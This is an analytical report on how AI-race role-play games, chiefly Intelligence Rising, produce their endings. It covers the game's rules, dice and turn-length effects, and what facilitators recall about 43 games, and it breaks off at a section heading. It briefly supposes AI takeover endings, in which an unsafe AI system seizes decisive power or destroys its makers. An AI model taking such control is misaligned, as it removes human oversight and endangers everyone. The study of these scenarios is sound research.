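# How often strategy games about AI races end with one dominant actor

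## What these games are and how their endings are classified

Strategy games about AI races are role-play exercises in which players represent governments, technology companies and sometimes AI systems as very advanced AI comes within reach. Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge began running them in 2017, and think tanks and governments have since adopted the method. Teams compete over several rounds, and a game may end with one country dominating the world, rivals sharing it with or without a treaty, or AI systems in charge.

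Nobody appears to have published a count of how a series of AI race games ended. The fullest account is *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), which describes what three senior facilitators learned from 43 plays of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. It reports that several teams often reach the goal together, and that it is "not frequent" for one side to build such a large lead that the game ends early. But it gives frequencies in phrases such as "most games" and "a large minority of games" rather than numbers.

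The short answer is imprecise. A more precise one requires careful definitions, because two people who watched the same game could honestly report different endings.

### Players, facilitators and open-ended play

The games descend from the wargame, a teaching tool from late eighteenth-century Prussia. Drawing on earlier work, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) write in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that role-play is worthwhile when outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, when nobody has a good list of the available choices, when large organisations may have to work together, and when the parties are in conflict and big changes are likely. An AI race fairly clearly meets these conditions.

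Most of the games are tabletop exercises, facilitated role-plays in which people represent states, companies or other actors and talk through their decisions as a scenario develops. A run is one complete play by one group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place the tabletop exercise between the decision game, in which players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, and the full-scale wargame, which can last more than a week and need a year of preparation.

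Intelligence Rising typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The teams represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. It usually has four to twelve players, according to *Intelligence Rising* by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge research centre where much of the game was developed. Each round represents two years, and a game often covers ten to fourteen years.

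In earlier, looser versions, players chose their own roles, and over about 30 events the designers tried out militaries, health services, advocacy groups and the United Nations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams with neither the capacity to develop advanced AI nor the authority to govern those who had it could do very little and tended not to affect the outcome much. That is a reasonable ground for leaving them out, but leaving them out also narrows the possible endings. For example, a game between the US government, the Chinese government and two companies is very unlikely to end with the European Union in charge.

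In each round, the teams negotiate and then commit to actions, some public and some secret. Avin and colleagues told players in the free-form games to pursue their role's goals and to stay realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely to happen.

The facilitator runs the game and decides what the players' moves lead to, which is called adjudication. Adjudication can rely on rules, dice or the facilitator's own judgement. In the free-form games, the results depended heavily on the facilitator's picture of how AI, companies and states behave, which Avin and colleagues call a "world model". The facilitator sometimes used a random number generator as well. In larger wargames, a separate group called the white cell often adjudicates, so that players have less reason to suspect the facilitator of bias. In a debrief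 after the last round, the facilitator reveals whatever was secret, and the players assess how well their role did against its goals and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. The ending therefore depends on both the players and the facilitator, and how much each contributes varies between games.

An open-ended game has no prewritten result and runs until something settles the race or time runs out. CSER says that early versions of Intelligence Rising typically continued until radically transformative AI (RTAI) emerged. RTAI is the most advanced level of technology in the game, comparable in effect to the industrial or agricultural revolution. Another open-ended exercise grew out of *AI 2027*, a forecast that came with two written endings. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a player's account, explains that a facilitator guides the group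 through outcomes beyond those two. A short decision exercise produces a result but doesn't play the race out to an ending. In the series that *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on for the research institute RAND, all the participants advise the US President on a single crisis, and play stops when they make their recommendation.

Games also differ in what their organisers want from them. Bartels, in a 2020 review that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, sorts policy games into four types:

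- System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a policy problem and of how it may evolve.
- Alternative conditions games vary the setting in which players decide, to see how the conditions influence the decisions.
- Innovation games look for new options that break with the status quo.
- Evaluation games judge what players do against a standard.

The type of game affects what a count of endings would measure. In a system exploration game, the count would mostly reflect what the participating experts already believed about AI races. In an innovation game, strange endings are successes, so they should occur more often than anyone expects them to in reality. Alternative conditions games are best suited to counting because the organiser can change one condition, run the game again and compare the endings. Intelligence Rising doesn't fit neatly into any of the four types. Gruetzemacher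 and colleagues call it a tabletop exercise built primarily for teaching, though they think its very broad range of possible actions also makes it useful for exploring plausible futures.

### Two questions to ask of every run

Discussions of AI races often describe four kinds of ending. In a unipolar ending, one actor, or one bloc acting as a unit, holds power that no other can check. In a multipolar ending, two or more independent actors hold the most advanced AI or can check one another. In an agreement ending, a deal to pause, share or jointly govern advanced AI still binds rival actors when play stops. In an AI takeover ending, AI systems hold decisive power and no human actor does.

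The human endings can't be ranked from most concentrated to most cooperative, with unipolar at one end, agreement at the other and multipolar in between. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton shows why. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enforces itself once enough people have adopted it.

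Whether rivals have bound themselves by agreement is separate from how concentrated power is, so an agreement ending can be unipolar or multipolar. A treaty on advanced AI with inspectors, a joint laboratory and the means to stop any member from breaking out creates a singleton if its institutions are strong enough. That ending is unipolar because the joint authority holds power that no member can check. A weaker treaty between two states that could each withdraw leaves the world multipolar.

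It is therefore better to ask two questions about every run. The first is who holds decisive power when play stops: one actor, several, AI systems or nobody. The second is whether a binding agreement holds. The answers combine as follows.

| Who holds decisive power | A binding agreement holds | No binding agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | A joint authority enforces a treaty on its members, or a dominant state keeps a deal with weaker ones | One state, company or bloc dominates the rest |
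| Several actors | Rivals who can check one another keep to a treaty | Rivals who can check one another have no treaty, and may still be racing |
| AI systems | Human rivals keep their treaty, but AI systems hold the power | AI systems hold the power and the human actors never came to terms |
| Nobody | A pact survives among the remnants of a collapse | War or disaster leaves no actor able to govern |

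Some of these boxes will be nearly empty in practice. The top left one includes both a joint authority that its members control and a superpower that happens to be keeping its promises, two situations that most people would want to keep apart. In the second, the deal may not bind anyone but the weak. A careful record would include which of the two occurred. Bostrom thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral, so classifying an ending as "unipolar" doesn't imply that the game went well or badly.

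The "nobody" row also needs a narrow reading. It covers only runs in which no actor, human or artificial, is left in a position to rule. A run in which an AI system destroys its makers and governs nothing afterwards would go there, not under AI takeover. A run that stops because time has run out, with the United States and China still rivals, belongs under "several actors", because the powers that began the game can still check one another even if nothing is settled.

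Whether a run ended in agreement can also be judged only after the facilitator has resolved the final moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe deals that players draft hastily near the end and often break within minutes, so counting every signed deal as an agreement would make such runs look far more cooperative than they were.

### When an alliance counts as one actor

Deciding what counts as one actor is harder. In a hypothetical ending set in 2034, the US government has allied with two American AI companies. Each of the three has its own copy of the world's most advanced AI system, and China's best system is too far behind for China to resist them.

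The same outcome can be classified in three ways. It is unipolar if the alliance counts as one actor, since no other actor can check the American bloc's power. It is multipolar if the alliance counts as three actors, since three independent parties then hold the most advanced AI. It could also be called an agreement ending, because two commercial rivals and a government have a working deal to share the technology.

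The way blocs are counted could change a tally substantially. Suppose that four runs out of ten ended with one bloc in control and one more ended with a single company in control. The unipolar share would be five in ten if each bloc counted as one actor, but one in ten if its members counted separately. The percentage alone would not show which rule was used.

A workable test is whether the alliance makes decisions as one. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has an entry on singletons that follows Bostrom's later work. Its criterion is that humanity must "behave roughly like a coherent agent", and the same standard can be applied to a bloc. Bostrom allows a singleton to contain many different independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, but somebody at the top must be able to settle disputes. In the invented case, if a company wants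 to deploy its copy of the system and the government says no, the three count as one actor if the government can enforce its refusal, perhaps because it controls the data centres. Otherwise they are separate actors, even if they are on good terms.

Facilitators' experience suggests that this test would often give different results for the two sides of the race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Chinese firms in their games typically support the state when it asks, and that some degree of nationalisation is often implicit throughout. American companies act behind their government's back much more often. An alliance with the same terms on paper would therefore count as a single unit more readily on the Chinese side than on the American side, so a fixed rule of always or never merging allies will misdescribe one of them.

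Actors can be divided too finely. In an eight-player version of the game that Avin and colleagues describe, every team had two people, either a president and a defence chief or a chief executive and the head of the AI lab. A strict enough test of who is really in control would split even these pairs. The sensible default is probably to count each team as the game defines it, and to merge teams into a bloc only where the run gives evidence of joint command. Where that evidence is thin, an organiser can publish both counts.

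### Being first and being dominant

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses to. The word "race" can also mislead, because it suggests that whoever finishes first has won. Bostrom writes that an agency with a decisive technological lead "could use" it to prevent others from catching up, and he treats a singleton as a plausible outcome. But a leader might decline to press its advantage or might bargain it away.

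Building the technology first does not guarantee such a lead either. The system has to do what its builders intended, and rivals must be unable to copy it, steal it or attack the people and data centres behind it before the advantage takes effect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how this can fail in the last round of a game. One bloc is ahead in AI research, but the other is ahead in cyber power and steals the research secrets. Both blocs may then be ready to deploy, when only one was before the theft.

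A game can also end with a dominant actor before anyone has built RTAI, though this is rare. It happens when a team gains a decisive strategic advantage through cyber power alone.

Endings are hard to classify when a game stops as soon as the most advanced AI appears, before a leader has had time to dominate or fail to. The players will know who got there first, but what the leader did next may be described only in the facilitator's closing narration, if at all.

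Avin and colleagues print one such closing text, from a free-form game in Cambridge in which three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. In the game's 2035, unemployment is 17.1%, most people are content because of a universal basic income and other social services, and China is about to settle its first 10,000 citizens on Mars. Multiple sources have confirmed to the *New York Times* that artificial general intelligence exists, and their confidence that the system is safe ranges from 25% to 75%. A reader cannot tell from this text who built the system, whether its owner can dominate the other two powers or whether any treaty covers it, so the run cannot go in any row of the table.

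## How the rules of Intelligence Rising produce an ending

Intelligence Rising began with almost no rules. In July 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried out a role-play about AI strategy with Shahar Avin of CSER. CSER describes it as a three-person game that "did not end well". Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran free-form versions for groups of 3 to 70 people. Avin and colleagues found that this format produced many different scenarios but made patterns across them hard to see.

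The designers produced the first structured version of Intelligence Rising at a five-day workshop in Oxford in September 2019. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, this version fixed the number of teams at four, gave each team numerical scores and set in advance which technologies teams could research. The designers held another workshop in February 2020, then moved the game online because of the pandemic and began testing that version in April. The online game had simpler research rules and added formal conditions for winning and for collective defeat. Its core rules hardly changed over the 43 games the facilitators reviewed, even after groups began to meet in person again in 2022.

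CSER now lists five versions, including an educational board game and a free-form role-play for large groups. A tally of endings should count each version separately. A version from 2023 added a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern advanced AI, and the designers similarly left games that used it out of the 43.

### One turn of the game

Two of the four teams play states, the United States and China. The other two play technology companies, usually Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, a round lasts about 30 minutes and a game lasts four to six rounds.

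Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI researchers, which the game calls "talent", between research projects and products. The policy actions can be almost anything the players can think of. For example, the US government might offer more visas to AI researchers, or China might blockade Taiwan's semiconductor exports. Because a team has only two policy actions, a US team that uses both on winning the next election can't also pursue a treaty with China that turn.

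A team can hide its research and one of its two policy actions, but the briefing slides require the other policy action to be public. A company can therefore sign a public pledge to stop advanced research and continue that research in the same turn.

All four teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. Alphabet has to decide whether to start its final project without knowing whether Tencent has started its own, so it must rely on a guess or a promise. If both companies start and succeed, they finish together, because the rules don't record who was a few weeks earlier.

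Dice rolls determine many of the results. According to the briefing slides, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice and counts each 5 or 6 as a success, so each die has a one in three chance of success. In the 2020 tabletop version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent the team assigned to it.

In an example constructed for this report, two companies start the last project in the same turn, one with five dice and the other with two, and each needs a single success to complete it. The larger company succeeds 87% of the time and the smaller one 56% of the time. Both finish in 48% of cases, only the larger company finishes in 39%, only the smaller one finishes in 7%, and neither finishes in 6%. The larger company is therefore more likely to tie than to finish alone, even with two and a half times its rival's talent.

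### The technology tree

The technology tree is a chart of what teams can research, in which progress on earlier technologies unlocks later ones. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that works with language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The tree has four levels, and the top level has two systems that count as RTAI. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single system that pursues goals as an agent. The other is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of more specialised systems that together could do the same range of work.

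Technologies also reward the team that develops them. On the sample cards in the briefing slides, a general language model adds one point of talent, a text-completion product adds one to the team's budget, and automated propaganda adds one to its soft power. A team with more talent rolls more dice for its next project, so an early leader tends to pull further ahead. On its own, this part of the rules favours a unipolar ending.

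Published research makes it harder for one team to dominate. When a team makes a basic breakthrough public, other teams can build on it, and several may then assign their talent to RTAI in the same turn. The facilitator can also introduce a breakthrough as an independent discovery by somebody outside the game, if the facilitator thinks it plausible that another lab had the same idea. A leader can therefore lose its head start even if it keeps its work secret and nobody steals it.

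The tree also makes it likely that somebody will reach the top. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they made AI advance faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to feel that progress might be quicker than expected, and the fast pace kept the geopolitics familiar throughout the scenario. They add that real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than they had anticipated. Because the designers chose the pace, the number of games that reach RTAI is weak evidence about how soon it will arrive.

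### How a team wins and how everyone loses

Each team has scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. Hard power covers military action. Soft power lets a team shape opinion, attract talent and influence laws. Cyber power covers hacking and defence against it. A team spends its budget on hiring or on strengthening its other scores.

The briefing slides give two ways to win:

- A team wins if one of its four scores is three points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn.
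- A team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS.

Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody develops AGI or CAIS without sufficient safety measures.

The three-point rule is the most direct route to a dominant actor, and it doesn't require RTAI. But the leader must hold the lead for a full turn, which gives the other three teams time to respond. They have six policy actions in that turn, while the leader has two. They can build up their own scores, attack the leader or hurry to deploy RTAI first. If the leader has an ally, each side has four actions, so a bloc has a much better chance of keeping the lead than a single team.

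Cyber power is probably the score best suited to an early win of this kind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that states usually have to build hard power in public, whereas teams can often build cyber power through private actions. Some technologies in the tree, such as automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, also add to cyber power, and a state can gain more by taking over a company. In one of their examples, China nationalises Baidu and the combined score gives it a decisive cyber advantage.

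A team can win under these rules while other actors can still check its power, so a record of who won doesn't show who held decisive power. A team that leads by three points in soft power has won, but its rivals still have their armies and AI labs. The slides also don't say that only one team can win by developing safe RTAI. If the United States and China both deploy safe systems in the same turn, both have met the condition and the ending is multipolar.

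Collective losses also need careful interpretation, because the designers built the game so that companies race ahead and generate "concerns" unless governments act early. Concerns are the harmful side effects of new AI products, and they cause much of the decline in global stability. Stability starts at 7 out of 10, and in an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. At that rate it would reach zero in about the sixth or seventh turn, when many games finish anyway. Governments that only react push the game towards collapse, even if nobody ever builds RTAI.

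Everyone loses whether stability collapses or an RTAI system proves unsafe, but a collapse may leave nobody in control, while an unsafe RTAI system might take control itself. Only the facilitator can settle which of these happened, in the closing narration.

### Why the rules make treaties hard to keep

Neither way of winning involves a treaty. Cooperation can help a team indirectly, by protecting global stability or spreading the cost of safety research, but a team does not win by keeping to a pause until time runs out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum. A player who wants to win has a reason to break a pause near the end, when the others have few turns left to retaliate.

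American elections also make long agreements less likely to last. They take place every two turns, or four years in the story, and a dice roll adjusted for things like unemployment, the state of the economy and foreign interference decides the outcome. If the presidency changes hands, the players may drop the previous president's strategy and any promises that went with it. A treaty signed in the third turn has to survive an election at the end of the fourth and, in a six-turn game, another at the end of the sixth. The Chinese team has no equivalent event, so the election rule makes the American side the less reliable partner.

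The facilitator may also run a defection check once the teams have a treaty. Each party indicates in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties have put a lot of effort into verification. For illustration, if each party independently had a 90% chance of complying, the chance of all of them complying would be 81% with two parties and about 66% with four. A treaty with more parties is therefore more fragile under this rule, unless verification improves as parties join.

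Because the check is optional, a treaty may still be standing when play stops only because the facilitator didn't ask the question that would have uncovered a cheat. A count of endings would record that game as an agreement, though the result might reflect the facilitator's choice rather than anything the players did.

A treaty among the four teams doesn't necessarily stop progress elsewhere. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat start-ups as outside shocks, and the facilitator can announce discoveries that no team made. This seems realistic, since a real treaty would have to deal with companies that never signed it. But players who want to halt the race then have to persuade the facilitator that the rest of the world has stopped too.

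Rules about nationalisation affect whether a bloc acts as one. When the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator usually requires extra checks, one for opposition in Congress and another for a legal challenge, in which the company uses its soft power. The facilitators regard complete nationalisation as acceptable in China but not in the West. Chinese teams seem to form a single actor more readily than American teams, as noted earlier, partly because of how facilitators resolve these attempts.

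### How theft closes a lead

A team can steal research secrets if its cyber power is strong enough. The targets can combine their cyber power to defend themselves, but an attack may still succeed because the result depends on dice. Theft therefore gives a team that is behind in research a second way to reach RTAI.

It does the most damage in the last turn, when it can change one bloc's win into a shared finish and the victim has no time to rebuild its lead. The leader could have used earlier actions for security, but it has only two policy actions a turn, and any it uses for defence can't go to talent or diplomacy.

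A few points of cyber power may thus decide whether the game has a multipolar ending or an early unipolar one. If cyber power is spread fairly evenly across the two blocs, each can steal from the other, which narrows research leads. But a team with far more cyber power than anyone else can win before RTAI appears.

### What a two-year turn does to a six-month lead

The length of a turn affects how close a race appears to be. A turn represents two years of story time in the structured game, but in the free-form games it could also represent one.

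In the author's illustration, which is not one of the game's rules, a race runs continuously, as a real one would, and is then recorded in turns of T months. The leader is equally likely to finish at any moment within a turn, and its rival finishes L months later. The rival's finish falls in a later turn only if the leader finished in the last L months of its own turn. When L is smaller than T, the probability of this is L/T.

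In a game with 24-month turns, a rival six months behind the leader has a 6/24, or 25%, chance of finishing in a later turn. If the leader finishes in March of the turn's first year and the rival in September, both finish in the same turn and the record shows a tie. If the leader finishes in October of the second year, the rival finishes the following April, in the next turn, and the leader appears to have won alone. With three-month turns, the rival always finishes in a later turn.

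In reality, American models have led Chinese ones by roughly this much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single capability score. It found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Its list of models ends in December 2025, so the gap may have changed since. The table shows how often the leader would appear to finish alone.

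| Lead over the rival | 24-month turns | 12-month turns | 3-month turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's minimum) | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| 6 months (assumed) | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 29% | 58% | 100% |
| 14 months (Epoch AI's maximum) | 58% | 100% | 100% |

In a game with two-year turns, the average lag would look like a tie about 71% of the time, and even the largest lag that Epoch AI measured would look like a tie more than 40% of the time.

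Newer figures suggest that the race may have tightened, but they measure different things. A later analysis by Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. That analysis compares types of release, not countries. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7% between the scores of the best American and Chinese models. This figure can't go into the formula because it doesn't show how many months the weaker side would need to catch up.

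Even lags in months depend on the method. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that labs release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model will seldom match an earlier American one exactly. An analyst can compare it with the next American model above or below it, but one comparison overestimates the gap and the other underestimates it. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results and compare those. Applying any of these numbers to the end of a race adds a bigger uncertainty, because the lag between two released models may differ from the lag between two RTAI projects.

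Long turns don't shorten leads on average. If a six-month lead appears as a two-year gap 25% of the time and as a tie the rest of the time, the average recorded gap is still six months. But no individual game with two-year turns can show a six-month lead. A two-year gap probably exaggerates how dominant the leader would be, and a tie hides the lead entirely. Six months might or might not be enough for a leader to use its system against a rival's project, and the players have no chance to find out.

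Long turns reduce playing time. At 30 minutes a round, ten years of game time takes two and a half hours if played in five two-year turns, and 20 hours if played in 40 three-month turns. Designers can use shorter turns if they start the story nearer to its end, as the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, does in its exercise.

Shorter turns would change the rest of the game too. If teams kept two policy actions a turn, three-month turns would give them eight times as many actions per in-game year. Rivals would have more chances to steal research, attack or negotiate before the leader finished. The formula includes only the effect of the calendar, not these responses.

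### The safety check

After a team reaches RTAI, the ending still depends on a safety check, a dice roll that determines whether the system it deploys is safe. When several teams deploy in the last turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone.

The chance that every system is safe therefore falls as the number of teams rises. If each roll has an 80% chance of success, that chance is 80% with one team, 64% with two (0.8 × 0.8) and 51% with three. The 80% chance per roll is an assumption, since facilitators have differed in how they judge the safety of an advanced system. With three teams, each system would need about a 93% chance of being safe to bring the overall chance back to 80%.

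Teams can have different odds of passing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that some labs may be well behind in safety research, because others haven't published theirs or because there is no time to adapt it to a different system. If a careful leader has a 90% chance of passing and a rival that hastily deploys a stolen system has a 60% chance, the chance that both pass is 54%. The theft has then lowered everyone's chance of a safe outcome from 90% to 54%.

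A joint project could avoid some of this risk. If the facilitator treats it as a single deployment, it needs one roll instead of two, which raises the chance of a good outcome from 64% to 80% at the assumed odds. Pausing to do more safety research could raise it further. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they typically still roll even when every party has kept to a strict treaty, because global governance and technical safety might both fail.

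The rules give a team reason to deploy despite the risk. Suppose the American bloc is about to deploy and China must decide whether to do the same. If China holds back, everyone has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, but China has no chance of winning through RTAI. If China deploys too, the chance of avoiding disaster drops to 64%, but China also wins whenever disaster is avoided. A player who mainly wants the world to survive should hold back, while one who mainly wants to win, or who thinks American domination would be nearly as bad as disaster, should deploy. Because the teams choose simultaneously, China may have to decide without knowing whether the Americans will go ahead.

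The separate rolls also assume that one system's failure is independent of another's. If both teams relied on the same flawed safety methods, their systems would tend to fail together. If the systems always passed or failed together, the chance of a safe outcome would stay at 80% however many teams deployed, and a multipolar finish would be less dangerous than it is with separate rolls.

The next table combines the turn length and the safety check to show roughly how much the rules alone can change a tally. It is again the author's illustration, and assumes a six-month lead, two competitors and an 80% chance of passing each roll. Play stops at the end of the turn in which the leader deploys, and the rival deploys too if it finishes in that turn.

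| Result | 24-month turns | 12-month turns | 3-month turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team deploys a safe system | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Two teams deploy safe systems | 48% | 32% | 0% |
| At least one system is unsafe | 32% | 28% | 20% |

The outcome in the top row is the closest to a unipolar ending, assuming a sole deployer goes on to dominate. Its share rises from 20% to 80% as turns get shorter, although the lead and the safety of the technology are the same in every column. Disasters also become less common because fewer games end with two teams rolling.

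## What facilitators report about the endings of 43 Intelligence Rising games

The rules of Intelligence Rising make some endings easier to reach than others, but only records of play can show which ones groups reached, and those records are thin. Most of the public evidence comes from the memories of Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped design the game, ran it 43 times between them and co-wrote the study of what happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues released the study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in the journal *Futures* in 2025. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had run none of the games and led the sessions in which the other three pooled their recollections.

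### What the facilitators had to go on

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game. Facilitators used it to describe what happened in the early, middle, late and end stages, and to rank eleven themes, including agreements, military threats and espionage, by how strongly they had featured. They completed it for 17 of the 43 games, or 40%. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

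Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Without consulting the others, each then listed answers to three questions about lessons for policymakers, recurring storylines and behaviours, and how their own views had changed. In a joint session, the three facilitators sorted their answers into clusters on a virtual board and discussed them.

This method is sensible for collecting lessons but poor for counting endings, because none of the three questions asked how the games ended. Facilitators brought up endings only when they thought them worth mentioning. A word like "often" reflects their shared impression, and the study doesn't give the number of games the word refers to.

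Each facilitator also saw only part of the series. According to the study's list of games, Avin ran or helped run 20, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15. In 33 of the 43 games, only one of the three was present. The facilitators resolved some things differently, such as attempts to nationalise a company, and they regularly swapped lessons over the four years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three sets of experiences are neither fully comparable nor independent.

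The 17 forms describe the final stage of play, so they should contain enough to classify at least some endings. The facilitators have not published such a classification. One based on these forms would leave out the other 26 games, which may have ended differently.

### Who played

Most of the players already cared about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to. A further 14 games had at least a couple of players from one of those two groups, so at most four games had none.

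Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, with 20 to 60 players each. Existing groups arranged the other 38, usually with 8 to 12 players:

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
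| Other | 3 |

Nearly half of the games were in the UK, and most of the rest were in the United States or online. The facilitators describe their players as relatively young, educated and affluent, and mainly from Europe and North America. Many felt more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. The reported behavior of "China" therefore mostly reflects how Westerners interested in AI safety imagined China would behave.

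AI also changed a great deal over the course of the series. According to the listed dates, 27 of the 43 games took place before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. The facilitators found that later players knew more about AI risk, which tended to focus play on race dynamics and the difficulty of coordinating. This may have changed how the games ended, but a single word describing all 43 games can't show a trend.

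### The frequency words

The table lists the study's main statements about how games ended or nearly ended, with the facilitators' own words for how often each thing happened. The last two columns apply the two questions from the first section to each statement.

| What happened | How often | Who held decisive power | Whether an agreement held |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one team reached RTAI on the final turn | "often" | Several actors, if the systems were safe and the teams belonged to different blocs | Not stated |
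| A decisive advantage in cyber power ended the game before RTAI | "not frequent" | One actor | Not stated |
| The runner-up attacked the leader to stop it reaching RTAI | "quite a few games" | Cannot be classified without knowing whether the attack worked | Not stated |
| Teams agreed to slow RTAI or develop it jointly | "few games" | Cannot be classified | Often not, since defections were "common" |
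| States raced each other directly | "a large minority of games" | Cannot be classified, since this describes the race and not its result | Not stated |
| A team used nuclear weapons | "a few games" | Cannot be classified | Not stated |
| A team delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns | "no team" | Cannot be classified | Not stated |

Only the first two rows give much information about who ended up in control, and only the fourth gives any about agreements. No row covers AI systems taking power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the final narrative "does not go well" if any deployed system is unsafe, but they don't report how often that happened, or whether the AI then ruled or left nobody able to rule.

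"Not frequent" describes only games that ended early because one side had already won. The study gives no frequency for games in which a single team reached RTAI alone and then dominated the others, which is what people usually mean by winning an AI race. Even if teams "often" finished jointly, sole finishes could have been nearly as common. The study therefore supports the claim that early domination was unusual, but not the broader claim that domination of any kind was unusual.

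The rows can't be added up either, because one game can belong in several of them. For example, a direct race between states might lead to a hasty treaty, a defection, an attack and a joint finish, all within the last hour of play.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues use imprecise terms for how often outcomes occurred. In the executive summary of the preprint, they write that races "often" produce national blocs in which the loser uses military action against the winner. Their detailed table has the runner-up attacking in "quite a few games". The abstract lists the emergence of international agreements as a key recurring theme, while in the table, agreements to slow or share RTAI appear in "few games". Both can be true if most of the agreements covered something smaller, such as sharing safety research, but someone who read only the abstract would expect many more treaties.

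The facilitators report that in "around a third of the most recent games", competition for computing power was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan and led to an invasion to seize its chip factories. This is the closest thing in the study to a proportion for any major event, and the facilitators say that this event didn't usually determine the outcome.

### More than one winner

The facilitators call their cluster on joint finishes "Winners take all rather than winner takes all". The reports don't establish that these finishes were a balance of power, in which two or more sides each hold advanced AI and keep one another in check, though the phrase could suggest that.

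A joint finish usually happens on the last turn, so play stops before anyone can find out whether the winners can restrain one another. One failed safety check is enough to end a game in disaster, so some unknown share of the joint finishes must have ended that way. The facilitators' summary counts those games as multipolar, although there may have been no human actor in power afterwards.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also use "multipolar" in a narrower technical sense, describing a scenario that isn't multipolar as one where "only one RTAI system emerges as dominant". Their definition is about the number of dominant systems, while the question here is whether independent actors can check each other.

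This matters because the teams often formed blocs. Players on the Chinese government and Tencent teams spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. Four teams make six possible pairs, and two of those pairs are blocs of a government and a company from the same country. If every pair were equally likely to finish together, a third of two-team finishes would put all the RTAI in one bloc. The true share, which the study doesn't report, is probably lower, because companies did most of the research and the two companies were in opposing blocs.

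Theft on the final turn sometimes led to joint finishes across blocs. Facilitators saw some of these games escalate rapidly into cyber or military attacks, while in others the blocs began to negotiate. Sometimes no team responded, and both blocs went on to roll for the safety of their systems.

### Companies, states and the idea of a single winner

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report frequent "pushback" from players when a game headed towards an outcome in which a single company grew rich enough to "capture the future" through a strategic advantage.

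The facilitators see two possible reasons. The players may have been right about how markets work, since competitors and governments tend to respond before one firm gets that far. Or they may have found it hard to imagine something unfamiliar, even though the East India Company, a trading firm that dominated much of its world in the eighteenth century, is a partial precedent. The study has no evidence to decide between them. It does give a reason to distrust a low count of company-dominated endings, because a facilitator may steer the story elsewhere when a whole room of players resists such an ending.

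Companies may also have held more power in these games than the labels suggest. When the American government brought AI firms under closer control, it usually did so through a public-private partnership. The firms often kept the final decision on whether to deploy RTAI, while the state supplied military protection. Such a game might be recorded as an "American victory" even though a company could settle the most important dispute, at least until the government was willing to use force against it.

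The study gives more detail about Chinese victories, though it doesn't count them. When China won, the players had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could. The facilitators attribute China's success in developing safe RTAI largely to how easily it nationalised its firms. They say they have become more accepting of the idea of China winning, especially if an agreement guarantees the autonomy of Western states.

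The facilitators base that condition on endgames they watched fail. States that were behind frequently started conflicts to stop a rival from locking in its values, even when the leader had worked hard on safety. The facilitators now think that in any world with one dominant RTAI system, an agreement protecting both democratic and non-democratic governments is critical. In the terms used here, they recommend a unipolar ending with a binding agreement. They also point out that a state that has just acquired decisive power could break the agreement.

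### Agreements and last-minute caution

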